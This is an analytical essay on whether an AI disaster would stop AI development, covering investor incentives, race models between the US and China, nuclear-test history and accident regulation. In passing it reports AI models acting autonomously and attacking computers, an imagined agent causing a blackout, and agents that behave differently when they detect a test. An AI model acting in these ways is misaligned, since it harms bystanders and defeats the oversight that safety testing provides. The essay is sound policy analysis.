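When Anthropic, a frontier AI company, first sold shares to the public in November 2026, the first risk listed in its prospectus was that its models had behaved in "unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways" and might do so again, as Mint noted. Anthropic still raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reported that the shares finished their first day 17 per cent above the offer price, while American indexes were at seven-month lows. Investors bought into a company whose products had already attacked strangers' computers. Nobody had died in those attacks, however, so the sale is weak evidence of what the same people would do after a disaster.

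### Harm that the company does not pay for

Investors may also stay calm because other people would bear much of the harm. Under limited liability, shareholders can lose what they paid for their shares but do not have to pay the company's debts. If a company owes more than it has and goes bankrupt, the people it injured share what is left with its other creditors.

Suppose an AI company has assets of 50, and there is a 1 per cent chance that its system causes harm of 400. The expected harm is 4, but the company can lose at most 50, so its own expected loss is only 0.5. A safety measure that cost 2 and removed the danger would therefore benefit society overall but lose money for the shareholders.

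Lawyers call a company "judgment-proof" if it could not pay the damages a court might order. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists this among several distortions that lead companies to take too little care. Another is "charity hazard", the hope of a government rescue. Shareholders keep all the profit if things go well, while victims and taxpayers bear any losses the company cannot cover. An investor could therefore think a disaster quite likely and still consider the shares good value.

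A company that spends more on safety similarly protects its competitors' reputations, but it pays the full cost. Trout points out that an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island would damage every company in the industry. The share prices of electricity companies in 1979 suggest how this could happen.

It is less clear how much of this applies to the largest developers. A company with other profitable businesses can pay for a lot of harm, as BP did after its 2010 oil spill. Google or Microsoft could probably pay for the Midwest blackout. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before it sold its shares, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), and that would also pay for a lot of harm. The argument is strongest for small firms like the imagined Corvane, and for catastrophes so large that nobody could pay for them.

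Companies also have to lose in court before they pay anything. Moran reported that a coalition of advocacy organisations had sued Anthropic and other developers, alleging that the companies knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. If judges accepted such claims before anyone had died, investors would have to account for the risk much earlier.

Insurance could make companies pay for some of the harm that their accounts leave out. An insurer that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to inspect its customer, charge more for dangerous work or refuse cover. But generous cover can also make a company more careless, because it has less to lose from an accident. Insurers usually prefer predictable losses and typically exclude catastrophes. Capelle-Blancard and Laguna observe that chemical companies could insure against damage to the plant and lost production, but could barely insure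 against injury claims or environmental penalties.

Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, thinks governments would have to intervene. He favours requiring the few leading developers to insure against catastrophe, ideally through a specialised insurer they jointly own. Such an insurer would watch the developers closely, because one disaster could ruin it. Without one, companies and investors leave much of the possible harm out of their spending decisions. Trout has a commercial interest in the idea, but his reasoning about incentives does not depend on it.

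Insurers could also slow AI down. If they refused after a disaster to cover any electricity company or hospital that used AI agents, many customers would stop using the agents within weeks, without any new law, and revenue would fall across the AI industry. Developers could still legally train new models, but fewer people might be willing to pay for them.

### How quickly confidence could go

The argument that commercial momentum would sustain AI development depends on continued funding. Much of that funding now has to come from outside the companies, and outside funders can quickly change their minds.

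Until recently, the largest technology companies could easily pay for their data centres out of their own earnings. In the first nine months of 2025, Amazon, Alphabet (Google's owner), Microsoft and Meta together took in $144 billion more cash from their operations than they invested. A year later the margin had shrunk to $1.3 billion, and Alphabet and Meta had stopped buying back their own shares. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times, reported that Alphabet, Amazon and Meta together spent $45 billion more in the third quarter than they took in.

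They are borrowing to cover the gap. Those four companies and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in nine months, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026), and Bank of America expects the largest data-centre companies to spend up to $1,163 billion in 2027, about $163 billion more than they will have. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that it might need more money "sooner than expected".

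High expectations make these companies fragile, and a standard formula shows why. If a company will produce cash of *c* next year, that cash then grows at a rate *g* for ever, and investors demand a return of *r*, the company is worth

value = *c* ÷ (*r* − *g*).

A growing company with *r* at 8 per cent and *g* at 5 per cent is worth 33 times next year's cash. If a disaster made investors slightly more nervous and slightly less hopeful, so that *r* rose to 9 per cent and *g* fell to 4, the company would be worth 20 times next year's cash. Its shares would have fallen by 40 per cent even if it had lost no customers. If the company had started with no expected growth, the same one-point changes would have lowered its share price by only 20 per cent.

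AI companies are an extreme version of the growing company. Anthropic ended its first day of trading worth about 26 times its yearly revenue, and revenue is much larger than the cash left for shareholders. New Constructs, a research firm quoted by Business Today, valued the company at $150 billion, less than a tenth of what buyers paid. Investors have already reacted sharply to news far milder than a disaster. When the four big technology companies published their third-quarter results, their combined value fell by nearly $900 billion because the cost of AI alarmed investors.

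The companies also have financial ties to one another. Mint noted that several of Anthropic's suppliers, including Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon, were already investors in it or would be after the share sale. If Anthropic could not pay for the computing it had ordered, these suppliers would lose both a customer and part of an investment, and would have less money for their next data centres.

The internet boom of the late 1990s ended this way. Telecommunications companies borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable, expecting traffic to grow even faster than it did. Then investors lost faith. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index lost more than three-quarters of its value between March 2000 and October 2002. WorldCom, one of the largest cable owners, went bankrupt in July 2002, then the largest bankruptcy in American history. Companies laid far less cable after the crash, though no accident had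 frightened them and no government had ordered them to stop.

People kept using the internet, though, and the cables remained in place. Global Crossing, which had laid cables under the oceans, listed more than $22 billion in assets when it went bankrupt in January 2002. A Singaporean company later bought a majority stake for $250 million and kept the network running. It was in the same position as the buyer who pays 40 for the half-built data centre, but it got much better terms.

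The telecommunications bust supports the opposing case more than people who rely on commercial momentum usually admit. It shows that investors can stop an expansion within two years, and an AI disaster would give them a better reason than the telecommunications companies did. An AI bust would probably also leave less behind, because chips don't last for decades as glass fibre does. Once growth stopped, a government would have less to lose by banning what remained. It might equally rescue the industry, especially if the armed forces depended on it.

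But a bust differs from a halt because nobody enforces it, and it ends when investors become hopeful again. Some developers would also still have money. The four largest technology companies took in $498 billion from their operations in nine months, much of it from advertising, shopping and ordinary software. Even if nobody would lend to them, they could afford to train new models, though they would have to build fewer data centres and persuade their shareholders to accept the spending.

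Anthropic's other shareholders could not stop its seven founders from slowing down, because the founders control 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, Dario Amodei promised on the day of the share sale to take as long as necessary to be confident that the company's systems were safe, and said that Anthropic would not "bend to either business or political pressure". But Mowshowitz, a commentator who read the prospectus closely, concluded that the company would not slow the frontier on its own. In his reading, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless it automates its own research.

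## Why would rival companies and states not stop?

Anthropic's founders have the votes to slow their company down, but OpenAI, Google and the Chinese developers could carry on without it. Governments face the same problem, because an American president could stop American companies after a disaster but not Chinese ones. Frightened customers could stop buying AI products, which would weaken the commercial motive to develop them. The strategic motive may survive a disaster better, because governments would still fear falling behind their rivals.

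Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that a country a few months behind in the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) could be "permanently left behind". AGI usually means AI that can do all or nearly all the mental work that people do. He thought the temptation to race ahead would make any arms-control treaty extremely unstable. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher who disagrees, quotes him at length as a typical example of the view that nobody can risk stopping.

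### How a shared catastrophe can fail to deter

Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2026) turns this view into a mathematical model in which two countries compete to deploy AGI. The first to deploy wins a prize, but its system may be misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its makers did not intend. If it is, both countries suffer the same catastrophe, including the one that held back.

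Let *V* be the value of the prize, *p* the probability that the system is safe, *D* the cost of a catastrophe to each country, *I* the cost of going first, and *S* the share of the prize that the second country gets. The expected payoffs are

going first: (1 − *S*)*pV* − (1 − *p*)*D* − *I*

going second: *SpV* − (1 − *p*)*D*.

A country is indifferent between the two when they are equal. The expected cost of catastrophe, (1 − *p*)*D*, is on both sides and cancels, which leaves

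*V* = *I* ÷ ((1 − 2*S*)*p*).

If the prize is worth more than this, each country would rather go first than second. The harm from a catastrophe, *D*, cancels out of the comparison, so a catastrophe that killed everyone would deter a country no more than one that killed a thousand people. Tan calls this the "cancellation effect".

In a simplified example with invented numbers, the prize is worth 100, second place is worth 0 and going first carries no extra penalty. The chance of catastrophe is 0.3, and it would mean a loss of 1,000.

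- Going first yields 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 1,000 = −230.
- Going second yields −0.3 × 1,000 = −300.
- If nobody goes, both countries get 0.

Both countries would be better off if neither deployed. But a country that is certain its rival will deploy can choose only between payoffs of −230 and −300, so it tries to go first. Without a rival, it would deploy only if the prize were worth at least 429. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of prizes large enough to start a race but too small to justify the danger. This region grows as the catastrophe gets worse, and its upper limit would rise from 429 to 857 if the catastrophe's payoff were −2,000.

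Suppose an AI disaster persuades both governments that the chance of catastrophe is 0.5. The expected payoff is then −450 for going first and −500 for going second, so each government still does better by racing.

Tan applies the same reasoning to warning shots. His examples are a trading agent that sets off a global financial collapse, a system that balances the electricity grid by cutting power to hospitals, and a pathogen that terrorists make with freely available models. He expects such events to change little, because they would raise governments' estimates of *D*, which cancels out. He allows an exception for a disaster severe enough to make governments change the payoffs themselves.

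### What the result depends on

Tan's conclusion is somewhat stronger than his equation supports. The harm from a catastrophe cancels out, but its probability *p* remains, and a disaster would probably change people's estimates of the probability at least as much as their estimates of the harm. In the example, the advantage of going first fell from 70 to 50 when the chance of catastrophe rose. That made no difference only because the example deducts nothing for going first. If it deducted 60, going first would yield −290 before the disaster, slightly better than the −300 from letting the other country go first. Afterwards it would yield −510, which is worse than −500, so each country would rather let the other go first.

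How much this matters depends on when the disaster comes. A developer with a finished system has already spent most of the money, so deploying it costs little more. A developer that has not yet paid for the next generation would save much more by waiting.

The most important assumption is that the rival will go ahead regardless. If the rival held back, a country in the example would get −230 by going ahead and 0 by holding back, so it would hold back too. Tan defends the assumption by arguing that the race is already under way, so each side has to treat the other's acceleration as the default. That argument depends on what leaders believe about each other, which a disaster might change.

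Tan also assumes that second place is worth almost nothing, because the first country with AGI would dominate the other militarily and economically. But if the second country could copy the first's system within months, it might keep a large share of the benefits. In the example, a 60–40 split cuts the advantage of going first from 70 to 14, which even a small extra loss would cancel out, and an even split removes the advantage entirely.

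The basic model assumes that the danger is the same whoever deploys, but Tan also relaxes this assumption. Suppose a country thinks its own system has a 0.2 chance of causing a catastrophe and its rival's has a 0.3 chance. Its expected payoff is now −120 if it goes first and −300 if its rival does, so the advantage of going first is 180 instead of 70. Tan calls the extra incentive the "saviour premium", and it grows the worse the catastrophe would be. People who fear AI most can therefore have the strongest reason to build it first, provided they trust themselves more than their rivals. Tan sees this reasoning in Dario Amodei's argument that Anthropic must be at the frontier to influence the industry's safety standards, and in Elon Musk's founding of xAI as a corrective to its competitors, though the two can't both be right that their own company is the safest.

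After a disaster, the saviour premium could push rivals in opposite directions. Suppose an American system causes the accident, and everyone concludes that American systems have a 0.5 chance of causing a catastrophe while Chinese ones still have a 0.3 chance. China's gain from going first rather than second rises from 70 to 270. The United States would get −450 by going first and −300 by going second, so it would do better to let China win. It is hard to imagine an American president accepting that conclusion, but after a Chinese accident, a president could easily accept the same reasoning and speed up.

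The disasters in this debate would also be less evenly shared than Tan's catastrophe. The imagined Midwest blackout, for example, killed Americans but nobody in China. If a country expects to suffer most of the harm from its own systems, that harm no longer cancels out, and fear of another accident gives the country a reason to hold back even if its rival does not. It would have to weigh that reason against the prize its rival might win.

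### Changing the payoffs

Tan wants governments to make unsafe deployment more expensive for developers. Nobody could collect a fine after a global catastrophe, so a developer would pay a deposit beforehand and forfeit it if it released AGI without an independent safety certificate. He calculates that the deposit would have to be 2*D* to make a developer as careful as a planner who counted the harm to both countries. In the example, that is 2,000, or 20 times the prize. Tan admits that nobody could pay that much when *D* is the harm from global ruin, but he thinks smaller deposits would still discourage some unsafe releases. He thinks the idea would work best for severe disasters that people survive.

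He would also have the winner share the prize. Other researchers proposed a "windfall clause" in 2020, under which AI developers would promise in advance to give away part of any enormous profits. In Tan's model, the share that removes the suicide region is

*S* = (1 − *p*)*D* ÷ (*I* + 2(1 − *p*)*D*).

If going first costs 60 in the example, the winner would have to give up 300 ÷ 660, or about 45 per cent, of what it won.

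A government could impose both measures on the companies in its own country. It could also order all of them to stop at once, so rivalry between American companies is not much of an obstacle to a halt in the United States. Some of their leaders might welcome the order. When Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown in September 2026, Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis, the former head of Google DeepMind, quickly agreed (Smith, 2026, *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*). Companies also briefly paused some of their own work that year.

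Nobody has that kind of authority over both the United States and China. No regulator could hold a deposit from either, and a country that had gained the overwhelming power Tan describes could refuse to share it. Smith, an economics commentator, concluded that people who want a slowdown need to make China "properly scared" as well.

### When restraint can hold

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) reached a more hopeful result from similar assumptions. In its model, built at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, two countries each choose between careful development and a faster approach that neglects safety. The first to build AGI gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. If only one rushes, the careful country has a smaller chance, *x*, of being first.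 If either rushes, both lose *c*, which stands for the risk of catastrophe.

Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.2. If both countries are careful, each can expect 60. A country that rushes alone can expect 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 20 = 84, minus *c*. Rushing therefore gains it 24 and costs it *c*. In general, a careful country has no reason to start rushing if

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) < *c*.

The left side is the part of the first-mover advantage that a country can gain by rushing. If *c* is smaller than that, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by rushing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither rushed. If *c* is larger, mutual restraint is stable. A disaster that raised both governments' estimates of *c* from 10 to 50 would make restraint possible where it had been impossible.

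But it would not guarantee restraint. If the rival is already rushing, a country loses *c* whatever it does, and it can expect 60 − *c* by rushing and only 36 − *c* by staying careful. Because *c* is subtracted from both, it does not affect the choice, as in Tan's model. Tan therefore agrees with Abraham and colleagues that a country does better by racing if its rival is certain to race. They disagree about whether the rival is certain to race, and Tan objects that the RAND model describes the moment before a race begins.

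Even the good outcome in the RAND model falls short of a halt. The careful countries still develop AGI, and the model assumes that one of them will succeed. The philosophy teacher's essay deals with a real stop, in which neither side builds, and finds the same pattern. Racing is the best choice whatever the rival does only if the chance of catastrophe is below

*V* ÷ (*V* + *D*).

If the prize is worth 100 and a catastrophe would mean a loss of 1,000, that threshold is about 9 per cent. Above it, the race becomes what game theorists call a "stag hunt". Two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, while either can catch a rabbit alone, so each will go after the stag if he is sure enough that the other will too. Katja Grace argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026) that even a selfish country would not clearly benefit from going fast.

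A disaster could therefore matter a great deal if it raised leaders' estimates from below 9 per cent to above it. Some leaders' estimates might never rise that far, just as the median sceptic in the 2023 forecasting experiment expected even very bad news to raise their estimate only to about 1 per cent.

Leaders who reached that point would still have to trust each other, and extending the example gives an estimate of how much. Suppose that if both countries race, each has an even chance of coming first. A country that races risks losing a safe outcome if its rival would have stopped, but if it stops, it risks coming second to a rival that races. The table shows how likely the rival must be to stop for stopping to be worthwhile. The numbers are illustrative.

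| Value of coming second if the system is safe | Chance of catastrophe 0.1 | Chance 0.3 | Chance 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82% | 13% | 5% |
| −100, as bad as winning is good | 90% | 23% | 10% |
| −1,000, as bad as the catastrophe | 98% | 63% | 38% |

Before stopping, a country that sees little danger has to be nearly certain that its rival will stop too. If the danger seems large, a modest chance can be enough, because racing against a rival that would have stopped is such a serious mistake. So a disaster could make a halt much easier to agree on, even between countries that would race if they expected each other to. The bottom row describes leaders who think defeat by the rival would be as bad as a global catastrophe, a view some American and Chinese officials may well hold. Such leaders need far more reassurance that the rival will stop.

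Abraham and colleagues conclude that promises are of little use without verification, because a country that believes its rival will accelerate will want to accelerate too. Tan agrees that monitoring would help at first, since a leading country that could see its rival was years behind would have time to be careful. But he warns that monitoring could later backfire, because a country that saw its rival about to finish might release an unsafe system to avoid losing.

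Abraham and colleagues also considered a race with many rounds, any of which might produce AGI. Countries earn something from ordinary AI in the meantime, and each can punish the other for rushing by rushing in every later round. Restraint is easier if AGI seems far off and careful development pays well now. Anthropic's rapid growth suggests that releasing better models quickly pays well now, which makes restraint harder. But the researchers note that rushing could cause minor accidents and a public backlash that slowed the country down. They left this out of the model, but it would give a country a selfish reason to be careful.

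In a later, bleaker RAND model, the United States and China each choose to sabotage the other when they play a single round, although they would grow fastest by cooperating (Root, 2026, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*).

### What nuclear rivals did after accidents

The Cold War offers a test, because the United States and the Soviet Union feared both each other and the weapons they were building. Tan thinks nuclear deterrence was easier to maintain than restraint over AGI would be. As long as each side could retaliate, a country that waited would survive, and the more destructive a war would be, the more reason each side had not to strike first. That argument is about using nuclear weapons, but building and testing them was much more like the AI race, and it led to serious accidents.

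On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, in a test called Castle Bravo. The bomb's designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons and got 15, because they had misjudged how one form of lithium in it would react. Radioactive ash fell on inhabited islands and on the *Lucky Dragon*, a Japanese tuna boat outside the declared danger zone. All 23 crew members developed radiation sickness, and the radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September.

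The cause was clear, and the backlash was large. About 30 million people in Japan signed petitions against hydrogen bombs. Jawaharlal Nehru, the Indian prime minister, called for a standstill in testing a month after the explosion. By then the United States had tested another hydrogen bomb at Bikini, with a yield of 11 megatons.

From November 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated. No treaty required this, yet the pause lasted almost three years, which is hard to reconcile with the assumption that a rival always goes ahead. It ended much as the models would predict, with the Soviet Union resuming tests on 1 September 1961 and the United States following two weeks later. In 1962 the nuclear powers carried out 178 tests, more than in any other year.

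They had also kept making weapons during the moratorium. The American stockpile roughly tripled, from about 7,000 warheads in 1958 to about 22,000 in 1961.

In August 1963, ten months after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. They could detect such tests from a distance. They left out underground tests, partly because they could not agree on inspections. The Americans had asked for seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would accept no more than three.

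The three countries never tested in the atmosphere again, but they tested a great deal underground. The world's nuclear powers carried out about 600 tests up to the end of 1963 and more than 1,400 afterwards. About two-thirds of all American tests came after the treaty. France and China, which did not sign it, tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively.

Castle Bravo made fallout a public issue, and the treaty dealt with it very effectively. The treaty is fair evidence that an AI disaster could lead to international action, because bitter enemies accepted a limit and kept to it. But the agreement took nine years, probably owed a good deal to the missile crisis, and let both sides continue the race in a form that hurt fewer bystanders. An equivalent agreement on AI might forbid agents from operating power grids while leaving companies free to train more capable models out of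 public view.

The crash near Thule, an American air base in Greenland, brought a faster response. During the 1960s the United States kept bombers with hydrogen bombs in the air at all times, so that a surprise attack could not destroy them all on the ground. In 1966 one of these bombers collided with a tanker aircraft over Palomares, Spain, and its four bombs fell, but the flights continued. On 21 January 1968 another bomber caught fire near Thule and crashed on the sea ice with four hydrogen bombs aboard. One of the seven crew members died. The bombs' conventional explosives went off and scattered plutonium over the ice, but there was no nuclear explosion.

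The air force stopped flying nuclear weapons on airborne alert almost immediately after the Thule crash. By then these dangerous flights were much less useful, because the United States had about 1,000 long-range missiles in silos and hundreds more on submarines. The country still had almost 30,000 warheads at the end of 1968 and kept bombers on alert on the ground until 1991. Thule is therefore weak evidence that a government would give up something it still thought it needed.

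In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to tell each other immediately about any accident that might cause a nuclear explosion. The world's nuclear arsenals kept growing until the mid-1980s.

### Washington and Beijing in late 2026

The American and Chinese governments have begun making similar arrangements for AI. In September 2026, after Xi Jinping visited Donald Trump in Washington, they announced regular talks on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about serious incidents. The next talks were due by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The two governments' official statements, printed in ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), were almost identical, but the White House called AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it. The Chinese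 foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

Neither statement included a promise to slow down. Around the same time, Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

The planned US-China AI incident channel might stop one government from mistaking the other's accident for an attack. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that an AI agent breaking into websites in either country could trigger a warning. But each government would have to make its companies report serious incidents, and the two would have to agree on which ones to pass on. Even if the channel worked well, neither side could use it to check whether the other had stopped training new models, which a halt would require.

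Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, told a panel that these limited results might be close to the most that relations between the United States and China could support. He thinks the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Both therefore have a reason to keep developing AI.

Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, was also cautious before Trump's next meeting with Xi. In a speech on 10 November, he said the two countries would share methods for testing advanced models before release but should "harbor no illusions" about their differences (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

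At a summit in Shenzhen the following week, Trump said that AI had "some bad elements" and that "we have to watch it". He also said he opposed "anything to control or stifle" the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. After the meeting, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But the agreement was not in any written statement from the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

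Kitsch Liao, a China specialist at the Atlantic Council, a Washington research institute, told Voice of America that AI mistakes would keep killing people "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider". He wanted governments to work out in advance how such errors could start or prolong a war. Some American politicians want to go much further. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, responded to a warning from Meta's chief AI officer in November by calling for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

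By December, relations had worsened again. The United States tightened its restrictions on Chinese companies that had been renting advanced American chips in South-East Asian data centres to train AI models. Beijing called this "economic coercion". American officials then warned companies about the growing risks of doing business in China, and the Chinese commerce ministry accused the officials of "malicious smearing", according to WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*. Trump and Xi still expected to meet in Miami later that month, their fourth meeting of the year.

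The chip restrictions could in principle make an American pause easier. Bessent thinks China is probably "many years behind" in building its own chips and the systems around them. If he is right, and the restrictions hold, the United States could stop for several months after a disaster and still be ahead when it resumed. Tan expects a leader in that position to put safety first. But Bessent argues that American laboratories must preserve their lead to counter dangerous Chinese uses of AI.

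## Why do governments usually repair a technology after an accident instead of ending it?

Even a government with no foreign rival would probably not end a technology after one accident. Most rich countries have agencies whose staff know how to investigate an accident, order a repair and let the work resume, but hardly any have an agency to decide whether a technology should exist.

### From emergency order to resumed work

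The Boeing 787 went through the usual sequence in 2013. On 7 January a lithium-ion battery caught fire in a 787 parked at Boston airport. Nine days later a battery overheated on another 787 during a flight in Japan, and the pilots made an emergency landing. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded American 787s the same day. Regulators elsewhere followed, and all 50 aircraft then in service stopped flying.

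Investigators traced the Boston fire to a short circuit in one battery cell, which had overheated the cells next to it. Boeing put more insulation between the cells and enclosed the battery in a steel box, with a pipe to carry smoke out of the aircraft. The FAA approved the new design in April, and airlines were flying the 787 again before the end of the month.

After an accident, governments usually issue an emergency order, open an inquiry, identify a specific fault, certify a fix and allow the technology back into use. Each step assumes that the technology will continue. The FAA grounded the 787 until airlines could show that its batteries were safe, so the order itself set the condition for lifting it. The investigators had to explain why a battery burned, and nobody asked them whether the world needed the 787. No procedure required an official to decide whether the aircraft should have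 a future, so ending it would have taken a separate decision. The Boeing 737 MAX went through the same sequence much more slowly, but it also returned to service.

Boeing kept building 787s throughout the grounding, although it could not deliver them. An order not to release a dangerous AI model could similarly leave its developer free to train the next one.

Repairing a technology after an accident has a good record. Flying became far safer over the decades partly because investigators kept finding faults and manufacturers kept fixing them. An official who proposed abandoning a useful machine over a faulty battery would have looked foolish.

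### When nobody can find the fault

The sequence fits AI less well because investigators may be unable to find a defect to repair. Training sets billions of numbers inside a model, and a mistake may not be traceable to a small group of them in the way that a fire can be traced to a burnt cell. In the imagined Midwest blackout, investigators could learn from the logs exactly what Corvane's agent did without learning why it misread the fault.

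But a regulator can approve a fix without fully knowing what caused the accident. Investigators never settled what had caused the short circuit in the 787's battery, so Boeing designed a box that would contain a fire whatever started it. An AI company could similarly limit what an agent can control and require a person to approve its most dangerous actions. Its job would be harder than Boeing's, because nobody can make an agent do the worst thing it is capable of and measure the result. Boeing's engineers knew how much energy a battery held and could set one on fire to see whether the box contained it.

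The remaining option is to test the repaired system many times. Suppose Corvane had survived and retrained its agent, and a regulator ran the new version through 10,000 simulated grid faults without seeing a serious error. When *n* independent tests produce no failures, the true failure rate could still, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, be as high as about

3 ÷ *n* = 3 ÷ 10,000 = 0.0003.

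If such agents handled 50,000 faults a year across the country, the test results would be consistent with up to 15 serious errors a year. Even that figure holds only if the simulated faults resemble real ones and the agent behaves the same way when it can tell it is in a test.

A regulator might accept such evidence anyway. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone explained how it worked, and the AI regulator Hinton proposes, modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration, would rely on statistics in the same way.

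If an inquiry could not find the fault behind an AI disaster, the outcome would depend on whether developers had to prove their systems safe or the government had to prove them dangerous. An airline needs permission to fly a new type of aircraft, so an unexplained fault keeps the aircraft on the ground. If AI developers needed permission to train a model, a temporary order to stop could become an indefinite halt that nobody had planned. American developers need no such permission, so an inconclusive inquiry would leave them free to continue.

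### Why larger changes are hard to make in time

Governments can do more than repair the fault if an accident draws enough attention to the technology. Political scientists call such an accident a focusing event, meaning a sudden, harmful and visible event that pushes a problem up the political agenda. One of them, Thomas Birkland, compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in *After Disaster*, measuring attention mainly through news coverage and congressional testimony.

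Earthquakes and oil spills had more effect on Congress than hurricanes did. Seismologists and engineers had campaigned for years for safer buildings, and they used each earthquake to press their case. Fewer experts had organised around hurricanes. Nuclear accidents got plenty of attention, but the supporters and opponents of nuclear power were already so well organised that neither side could easily get its way.

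After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, Congress made large changes to the rules for tankers but let them keep carrying oil. It had argued for about 14 years over who should pay for spills. In August 1990, 17 months after the ship ran aground, it passed a law that made companies liable for much more of the damage and required new tankers to have double hulls.

Birkland (1998) found in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* that interest groups often try to expand or contain an issue after such an event. After the Midwest blackout, an AI company would want Congress to discuss grid control software, while its critics would want the discussion to be about AI.

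People who wanted to end a technology after an accident would not have long to argue for it before public attention faded. *Up and Down with Ecology* (Downs, 1972) described how the American public becomes alarmed about a problem and then bored with it, usually before anyone has solved it. Anthony Downs, an economist, divided this process into five stages in a passage reprinted in *Issue-attention cycle* (2018). In the first, only experts and interest groups worry. In the second, a dramatic event alarms the public, and people feel confident that the country can solve the problem quickly. In the third, they learn what a solution would cost and that millions of people benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem. In the fourth, they get discouraged or bored, and another issue replaces it. In the last, the problem gets only occasional attention.

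A halt would be especially vulnerable at the third stage, when people who had demanded safety learned that they might lose their jobs or part of their pensions. A repair costs the public much less, so it is more likely to survive. Public interest can also fade quickly. According to the textbook chapter *Policy Streams and “Windows” of Opportunity*, support for stricter American gun laws can rise by up to 20 per cent after a mass shooting, but public interest generally fades within a month.

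However, Downs also noticed that agencies and programmes created while people are paying attention almost always outlast that attention. An AI regulator set up after a disaster could still be operating ten years later, although it would probably inspect AI companies rather than close them. And Downs was describing problems that most people do not suffer from directly. If AI accidents kept happening, or if people also blamed AI for losing their jobs, attention might not fade as he described.

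American voters already care about AI without a disaster on the scale of the Midwest blackout. In a November 2026 NBC exit poll, more than half of respondents said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

Attention to a problem changes little if nobody has a proposal ready. John Kingdon, an American political scientist, argued in 1984 that policy changes only when people notice a problem, a workable solution exists, and politicians want to adopt it, all during a short "window of opportunity". Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain in *Multiple streams analysis* that the solution usually has to come first, because attention can move to another problem in weeks, while specialists may need years to work out a policy that others will accept. Advocates therefore prepare their proposals early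 and wait for a suitable crisis, though most windows close before anyone can use them.

During those years of preparation, specialists modify a proposal until it seems practical and affordable, often by making it smaller. Someone who began with a plan to halt frontier AI might end up with a licensing bill that more legislators could support, and that bill, rather than a halt, would be ready when the disaster came.

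### Jobs, skills and rules

Large technologies also become harder to stop as people organise their work around them. The historian Thomas Hughes called this "technological momentum" in his study of electric power. *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020) explains that once engineers have acquired specialised knowledge and ways of working, the system has an inertia that is hard to overcome.

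Hughes (1991), in *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems*, counted company managers, investment banks, university engineering departments, regulators and public opinion as parts of an electricity system, along with its machines. An accident might discredit a turbine, but the bankers and professors would still have their jobs and their reasons to want electricity. *Momentum*, an essay on his theory, uses American cars to show how alternatives to a technology can disappear. Builders put up remote suburbs, cities dismantled their public transport, and eventually many people could not get to work without a car.

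Rules can add to a technology's momentum. In physics, momentum is mass multiplied by speed, and FreedomLab's *Technological momentum* counts regulations and design standards as part of a technology's mass, along with the companies committed to it and the money they have invested. A new law on AI agents would create work for auditors, inspectors and compliance lawyers, few of whom would gain from a halt.

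By this comparison, frontier AI is developing quickly but is still less entrenched than the electricity grid. Its chips become commercially obsolete within a few years, and most offices could still function without it, though less conveniently. Halting AI after a disaster in 2027 would therefore meet less resistance than halting it after one in 2037, when staff in hospitals and tax offices might no longer know how to work without it.

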